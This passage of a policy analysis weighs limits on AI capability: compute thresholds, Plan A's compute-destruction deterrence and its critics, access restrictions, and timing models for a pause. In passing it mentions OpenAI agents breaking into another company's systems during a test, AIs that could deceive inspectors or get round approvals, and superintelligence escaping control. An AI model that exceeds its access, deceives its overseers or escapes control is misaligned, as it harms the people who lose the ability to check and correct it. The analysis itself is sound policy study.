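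| Nanotechnology | Near the human pace | Somewhat faster than the human pace | Better simulations and tools | Possible, perhaps within years |
| Emulation and enhancement | Cheaper brain maps, embryo screening | A human emulation in the late 2040s or much later | Perhaps somewhat sooner | An emulation perhaps within several years |
| Weapons | Less help from new AI | Today's hacking ability spreads | Depends on access to dangerous tools | Much more capable help |
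| AI research | Automation forbidden | Work on more capable AI forbidden | People lead, with AI assistance | Technically possible, so it needs its own ban |

The biggest difference between neighbouring columns is in industry, where moving from tools to top-expert AI removes the need for human workers. Medicine changes less from one limit to the next.

### No test for what an AI could invent

Nobody has a test for which technologies a model could develop. Developers can measure whether a model answers virology questions or finds software flaws, because they know what counts as success. To find out whether a billion copies could design a nanofactory, someone would have to let them try, and if they failed after six months, they might still succeed given six years.

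Even a narrow ability can take time to measure. OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached the company's critical level for hacking, which is one of the easiest abilities to test. TED-AI is defined by a thought experiment that no inspector could carry out, so Plan A's regulators would have to judge from smaller tests, such as time horizons, which are themselves uncertain.

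Another problem is that developers can test a model only after they have trained at least part of it, so a company may cross the limit before any test shows that it has. Regulators could guard against this by requiring developers to stop well short of the limit. But if regulators didn't know whether the next model would be 10% or 100% more capable, the margin might have to be so wide that it ruled out much of the AI that the limit was meant to permit. A model's abilities also depend on its surroundings, so a thousand copies with laboratory robots and shared notes may succeed at a task that one copy in a chat window fails.

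A limit on training avoids some of these problems, because inspectors can count chips before a run begins. But it becomes looser every year. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given ability by a factor r of three to six each year. To keep the permitted ability constant, regulators would have to lower a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations after t years to

10<sup>24</sup> / r<sup>t</sup>

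After five years, the limit would be 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations if r is three, and 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> if r is six. Both are below the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. A cluster of 16 H100s could finish a training run at the higher limit in three days and one at the lower limit in a little over two hours. If governments left the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> instead, it would become legal in about 2.6 to 4.2 years to train a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today.

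This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. If the restriction worked perfectly, r would be one and the limit would never need to change. But a new algorithm can fit in a few pages of notes, and finding it may need only small experiments. Chips are expensive, and few factories make them, so they are much easier to track than ideas. The treaty would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research.

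The bill's precursor traits also need thresholds, even though they appear to test for danger directly. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a court would have to decide how much deception counts. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic may or may not show that AI "greatly" accelerates research. As Reason points out, "automate" has no such qualifier, so the first trait could apply to an agent that completes even small parts of the work.

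### The "dry tinder" problem

Plan A lets computing power grow while it holds AI's abilities down. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that if the deal collapsed, anyone with enough chips could start an intelligence explosion that would be much faster than one that began today.

Davidson uses the chip growth in the AI Futures Project's scenario and the project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The last column shows how long an explosion would take if the same explosion would have taken a year with the chips available in 2030.

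| Year the deal collapses | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100 times | about 25 times | about 15 days |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | about 625 times | about 14 hours |

Companies could also keep studying new algorithms as long as they published them, so a country that broke the deal could immediately use every method the consortium had banned. Many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try, and each might fear that another would go first, which would give all of them a reason to break the deal.

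Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other country. A country that caught its rival cheating could stop sending the messages and bomb the rival's data centres.

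Davidson sees three difficulties with this. The victim would have to detect the cheating within days at most, although the cheater might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for ways to deceive inspectors. The victim would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheater could defend them or copy its new AI elsewhere. Finally, the victim's leaders would have to choose to go through with it, which is the difficulty that worries him most.

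In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would attack in return. Here the same fear would discourage countries from enforcing the plan. If China destroyed America's data centres to stop it cheating, America would destroy China's, so China's leaders might prefer to keep theirs and join the race. China would also be further behind after the exchange. In Plan A's scenario, the United States has a little under twice as much computing power as China in 2040, but ten times as much in the "cold storage" that would survive. Permanently stopping the cheater would also require destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

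This last difficulty is the most convincing of the three, because better inspection equipment would not solve it. Davidson suggests that the countries could program highly reliable AI to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but governments would have to trust AI with military force during a pause they are maintaining because they don't trust it enough.

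The table's shortest durations are less convincing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that some steps take time however many chips are available. If researchers must wait a week for the result of each attempt before starting the next, an explosion that needed 20 attempts in a row would take 20 weeks, even in 2040. The estimate of a fivefold speed-up also becomes less reliable when Davidson applies it four times over. His main point holds despite both objections, because a 20-week explosion would still leave much less time to react than one that lasted a year.

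Another commenter doubted that language models posed an imminent danger, arguing that they learn deep new skills only through slow retraining and so will not do research much faster than people in the next few years. The commenter still considered the stock of chips dangerous, because someone might discover a better kind of AI at any time and would then have the hardware to exploit it.

Supporters of Plan A also think cheating would be hard. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one argued that a secret project on illegal chips would struggle to stay hidden and to use the legal expert-level AI. This is a good answer to the danger from a small group, but a weaker one to the case Davidson worries about, in which a government openly or secretly uses its legal data centres for forbidden research.

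Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories first, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas persuading countries to destroy valuable chips they already had would be very hard. But better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. A push for efficiency may also favour models that reason in internal codes people can't follow, whereas more computing power lets developers use large models that reason in readable text. Fewer chips would also run fewer AI experts for medicine and industry, which would reduce the benefits of AI.

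How much the problem matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster would add little danger. But if a chip shortage would otherwise have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10%, the plan could make things much worse. He is sympathetic to the plan overall and only leans towards his alternative.

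### Ngo's critique, and the replies

Richard Ngo, a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project, wrote his critique at its request. He objects that readers can't tell which parts of the scenario its writers want and which they expect. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, and by 2040 people hand control of the world to AIs. Ngo considers this far too abrupt for ordinary people to understand or consent to. He advised the project to remove every date after the deal, since nobody can predict how fast safety research will go or what citizens will vote for.

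The AI Futures Project distinguishes the policies it recommends from the effects it predicts, which clarifies some details, but a handover in 2040 could be either a recommendation or a prediction. Ngo's advice about dates seems right for any capability limit. A limit that expired in 2040 would end ten years too early if safety research took until 2050, and would last five years longer than needed if the research finished in 2035. The Statement on Superintelligence and the MIRI treaty avoid this problem by tying the end of their limits to conditions, although somebody would have to decide when those conditions had been met.

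Ngo also thinks the plan focuses too much on a race between the United States and China. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, which would make their leaders more cautious. An international deal would then last longer if it grew out of each country's existing laws. If it came from the top instead, a government could use it to strengthen its power at home.

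In a similar dispute under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan argued that public research and mutually assured compute destruction would be a significant improvement even if countries had to improvise everything else, and invited critics to suggest a better international structure. This doesn't answer Ngo's point about domestic law, but the two approaches are compatible. For example, a national law requiring companies to publish their research would make an international deal easier to verify.

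Ngo's third objection is that the plan assumes AI will suddenly become far more powerful. He points out that, ten years ago, someone shown today's test scores would have expected a transformed world, with AI holding political power or making far-reaching scientific discoveries. Scores have risen much faster than AI's effects on the world, and he suspects it may be hard for AIs, as it is for people, to combine many small contributions into lasting progress.

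One of the plan's writers replied that his past forecasts had been fairly accurate and that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than the group predicted. He added that speeding up AI research is an effect on the real world, and probably the most important one. Events since July have supported this reply, especially thousands of agents combining their work on Navier–Stokes and the acceleration at Anthropic. But both examples involve work on computers, so Ngo's doubt still applies to factories, hospitals and governments.

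The AI Futures Project called Ngo's and Davidson's criticisms constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, but accused another critic of misrepresenting its proposal.

### Restricting access and knowledge instead

Luuk, whose simulations compared researchers of different intelligence, would limit what AI may do and know, but not how intelligent it can be. An AI might need approval before running certain experiments, and developers might keep some dangerous information out of its training. In biology, this could mean controlling DNA orders, access to automated laboratories, and data on the most dangerous viruses.

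This approach would spare regulators from measuring intelligence or guessing what a model could invent, and let them be strict about viruses and relaxed about cancer drugs. In Luuk's simulations, requiring approvals for the most important tests nearly doubled the time a superintelligent agent needed for physical research. If the agent lacked a dangerous piece of knowledge, it would have to rediscover it through slow experiments that inspectors might notice.

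With digital tests, the same agent needed only about a hundredth of the time. Withholding knowledge would therefore delay the agent very little, because it could quickly work out what was withheld. Moonshot's attempt to keep hacking knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro had little effect, which is consistent with this. In the simulations, digital research with approvals was still 19 times faster than physical research without them.

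Luuk's approach also works only if an AI can't bypass the approvals. A laboratory can refuse to hand over a virus, but an AI needs only a computer to run a forbidden program, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems during a test. The approach is therefore weakest for hacking and AI research, where an AI could use its unrestricted intelligence to get around the restrictions.

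AI research does need one physical resource, large numbers of chips. Controlling access to them is the closest equivalent to controlling access to a laboratory, so applying Luuk's advice to AI research would require much of the chip monitoring in the MIRI treaty.

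## Weighing the benefits a limit would delay against the risks it would avoid

Every day 170,000 people die, or 62 million a year. Most die of illnesses that come with age, and sufficiently advanced medicine could save many of them. If superintelligence did the work of hundreds of millions of excellent medical researchers, cures that people would otherwise find in the next century might arrive within years. Each year of delay would then mean that millions of people die who could have been saved, and nobody could compensate them later.

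Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He replies to the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds it by saying that everyone will also die if nobody does. This is the best argument against a capability limit, and supporters of a limit can't answer it just by pointing to the danger of extinction. But the only deaths that count against a limit are those that superintelligence would prevent and the permitted AI would not.

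### A ten-year delay in numbers

The cost of a ten-year delay is

10 × (yearly benefit of superintelligence − yearly benefit of permitted AI)

Suppose that superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, or 31 million a year, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people. These numbers, and the two shares in the table, are illustrative. The last column shows how much the delay must reduce the probability of catastrophe to save as many lives as it would lose.

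| Share of the benefit that permitted AI delivers | Lives the delay costs | Reduction in risk needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| 20% | 248 million | 3 percentage points |

If superintelligence would prevent all deaths, the figures in the last two columns would double. If it cured diseases without slowing ageing, counting lives would exaggerate the harm of delay, because many of the people it saved would live only a few more years.

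Permitted AI would deliver 80% of the benefit if it produced the same treatments two years later than superintelligence would have. A two-year delay seems plausible for ordinary medicines under a limit set at TED-AI, because clinical trials would take most of the time in either case. It seems less plausible for treatments for ageing, or for AI frozen at its present level. If the frozen AI were eight years behind, it would deliver 20% of the benefit. A lower limit therefore needs a larger reduction in risk to justify it.

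The reduction also has to account for dangers from the AI that the limit permits. If a limit cut the risk from superintelligence by five percentage points, but people faced an extra 0.3% chance of a fatal engineered plague in each of the ten years, the net reduction would be only about two points. That would be enough in the first row of the table but not in the second.

### Bostrom's timing model

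In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks which launch date would give the people alive today the most years of life. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch had a probability x of killing everyone, it would still raise life expectancy as long as

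(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Waiting can be better than either, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. If p<sub>0</sub> is the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

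t = (1/r) × ln(p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>))

The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
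| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. Very fast research soon makes the risk low enough to launch, while during very slow research people die waiting for little reduction in risk. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch in the model is when it reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by only two percentage points, and 2.5% of people would die in that year.

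However, 2.5% is too high. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years that the average person has left, but most people are young, and only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. At 0.75%, his formula would justify waiting 20 years instead of nine for a 50% risk that fell by 10% a year, and 11 years instead of eight months for a 20% risk. Bostrom's waits are too short, though these are somewhat too long because people would grow older in the meantime.

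He tests other assumptions himself. People who care less about the distant future have less reason to hurry towards a very long life. If they discount each future year by 3%, an 80% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 76 years instead of 14. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait drops to 27 years. The best date is earlier for the old and the sick, who gain most from an early launch, than for someone who is young and comfortable.

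In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI and before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50% and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The analysis fits a pause of a few years at TED-AI much better than a freeze today, which would use up the waiting time before the most productive research could begin.

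The best pause would be much longer if lesser AI had already improved medicine. If it had reduced the death rate to one in 1,400 a year, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years for a starting risk of 80%. With a discount rate of 1.5%, these pauses would be about 15 and 34 years.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's model counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this leaves out all future generations, whose importance Bostrom has stressed in earlier work. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

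A commenter under Bostrom's paper similarly argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not endorse it as the whole truth. Another commenter defended the view, arguing that people's spending and falling birth rates suggest they care mostly about the living. But people who care less about future people may still care whether there are any.

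Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, considers the timing from humanity's point of view. If the aim is for humanity to survive, ordinary deaths do not affect the calculation. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research improves the odds by more than the yearly chance that something else will destroy humanity. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, and that research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. The best wait is then 29 years if the risk from AI starts at 20%, and 38 years if it starts at 50%. Bostrom's model gives eight months and nine years for the same two cases.

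Even so, Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks. This is a reason not to leave the decision to company leaders, who would share in the benefits but bear only a tiny part of the loss to future generations.

### Promising both safety and speed

A government that slows AI down may want to promise both that the danger will stay below some level and that no rival country will overtake it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a government can keep both promises. The first sets a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month. The second sets a deadline for each level of ability, which AI must reach no more than a year later than it would at full speed, since a rival might catch up in about a year. Whether the government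 can meet both limits depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

Gan's example uses the AI Futures Project's guesses. At full speed, companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates all programming to TED-AI, with a 75% chance that people would lose control along the way. The ceiling is about 5% a month for the three leading companies together. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

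The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus another 12. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take longer than 30 months, and no policy could both complete them and meet the deadline.

Gan proposes putting all computing power into safety research for a year, then following the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development that would have used half of it uses only an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. This policy keeps both promises if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. Between 57% and 69%, another policy might work, but Gan has not found one.

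These percentages illustrate how the problem works and are not estimates of the real risks. The assumed productivity of safety research comes from a guess that careful regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the danger, because people would spend longer alongside models they couldn't control. In one such case, limiting AI research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A ceiling of 5% risk a month would still allow a total risk of up to 77% over 30 months.

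Gan's results partly conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. In Gan's main example, a year's pause works best at the very beginning, because what researchers learn during it protects people from every later model. Pausing then leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. The best time moves to the ninth month only if, as AI improves, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. Even then, the later pause leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for the early one. A late pause may still be right, but the case for it depends on early safety research being of little use for later models.

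### When countries would gain from stopping

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) shows that whether a country does better by racing depends on how bad its leaders think a loss of control would be. Many people think racing is always better, so no country will stop. In the paper's model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much it matters who wins. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control and both countries lose C. A country that pauses creates no such risk.

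Roussel and colleagues' formulas give three outcomes for a contest between two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, where the winner takes everything (W = 1).

| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning | Outcome |
|---:|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both countries race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
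| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser shared some of the benefits, so that W was 0.7, the boundaries would fall to 0.8 and 5.9. An unequal contest is harder to stop because the country that is behind has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. If W was 1 again and one country had a 90% chance of winning when both made the same choice, the leader would pause and the other would race whenever the cost was between about 1.0 and 3.7.

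A country would surely lose more than nine times as much from extinction as it could gain by winning. Under the model, then, leaders who believed that racing carried a 15% chance of extinction would stop without a treaty. They haven't stopped, which suggests that they think the chance is much lower or that they expect something less than extinction. Roussel and colleagues argue that opinion is shifting and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But a poll of the public is weak evidence of what leaders think.

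The model's assumptions are also more favorable to a moratorium than real conditions would be. Each country chooses only once and knows the other's choice when the outcome is settled, so neither can cheat in secret. A country that pauses can still win, because "pausing" in the model means developing superintelligence slowly and safely. A permanent ban would rule out that win, so the figures in the table would no longer apply.

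### Protection against other catastrophes

One objection to any long delay is that it would leave people facing every other danger, including those from existing AI, without a superintelligence to protect them. Under Binder's rule, if the yearly chance of some other disaster destroying humanity were 1% instead of 0.1%, the best wait would fall from 29 years to eight when the risk from AI starts at 20%, and from 38 years to 17 when it starts at 50%. The objection is therefore serious if lesser AI makes the world much more dangerous.

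But this argument assumes that only superintelligence can reduce these dangers. If better masks, cleaner air and faster software repairs cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%, the best waits would rise back to about 23 and 31 years. Superintelligence would also have to be under control to protect anyone, so the argument supports building it early only if the risk from building it is already fairly low.

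### How lesser AI changes the incentives

Strong AI below the limit might make people less eager to go further. Someone whose cancer has been cured has less reason to accept the risks of superintelligence, and if permitted AI delivers 80% of the possible benefit, only 20% is left to gain. Supporters of a limit could then expect it to become more popular as the benefits of permitted AI arrived.

This probably works better on patients and voters than on governments. Countries compete for an advantage over their rivals, and a country with slightly better AI might still win a war even if both sides had excellent medicine. Companies are in a similar position, because customers may all switch to the best model. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, cures for disease do little to reduce W.

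If the effect did work on everyone, it could keep a limit in place for too long. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each time the pause was due to end, the people in charge might be healthy and comfortable enough to prefer another few years of safety. Tying the end of the limit to evidence about safety would help only if the limit's supporters had agreed in advance what evidence would be enough.

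The opposite worry is that lesser AI would make superintelligence so cheap to build that somebody will build it. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three to six a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost between $5 million and $37 million in three years. Far more governments and companies could afford that, and they could have millions of expert AIs to help. They might also have more to gain. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord points out that when progress suddenly accelerates, the first developer to have AI improve itself could gain a lead of many years over rivals who were only slightly behind.

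Being cheap to build doesn't make superintelligence attractive to someone who expects to lose control of it, though. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build it, because gradual progress would let leaders see the danger in existing systems instead of imagining it. Governments can also keep superintelligence expensive to build by restricting chips and research, as the MIRI treaty would.

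This reply works well for the large powers but less well for others. Two governments that fear superintelligence can watch each other's data centres, but they can't rely on every smaller country and company to share their fear. Once the last step costs a few million dollars, any one of them that doesn't fear superintelligence could take it.
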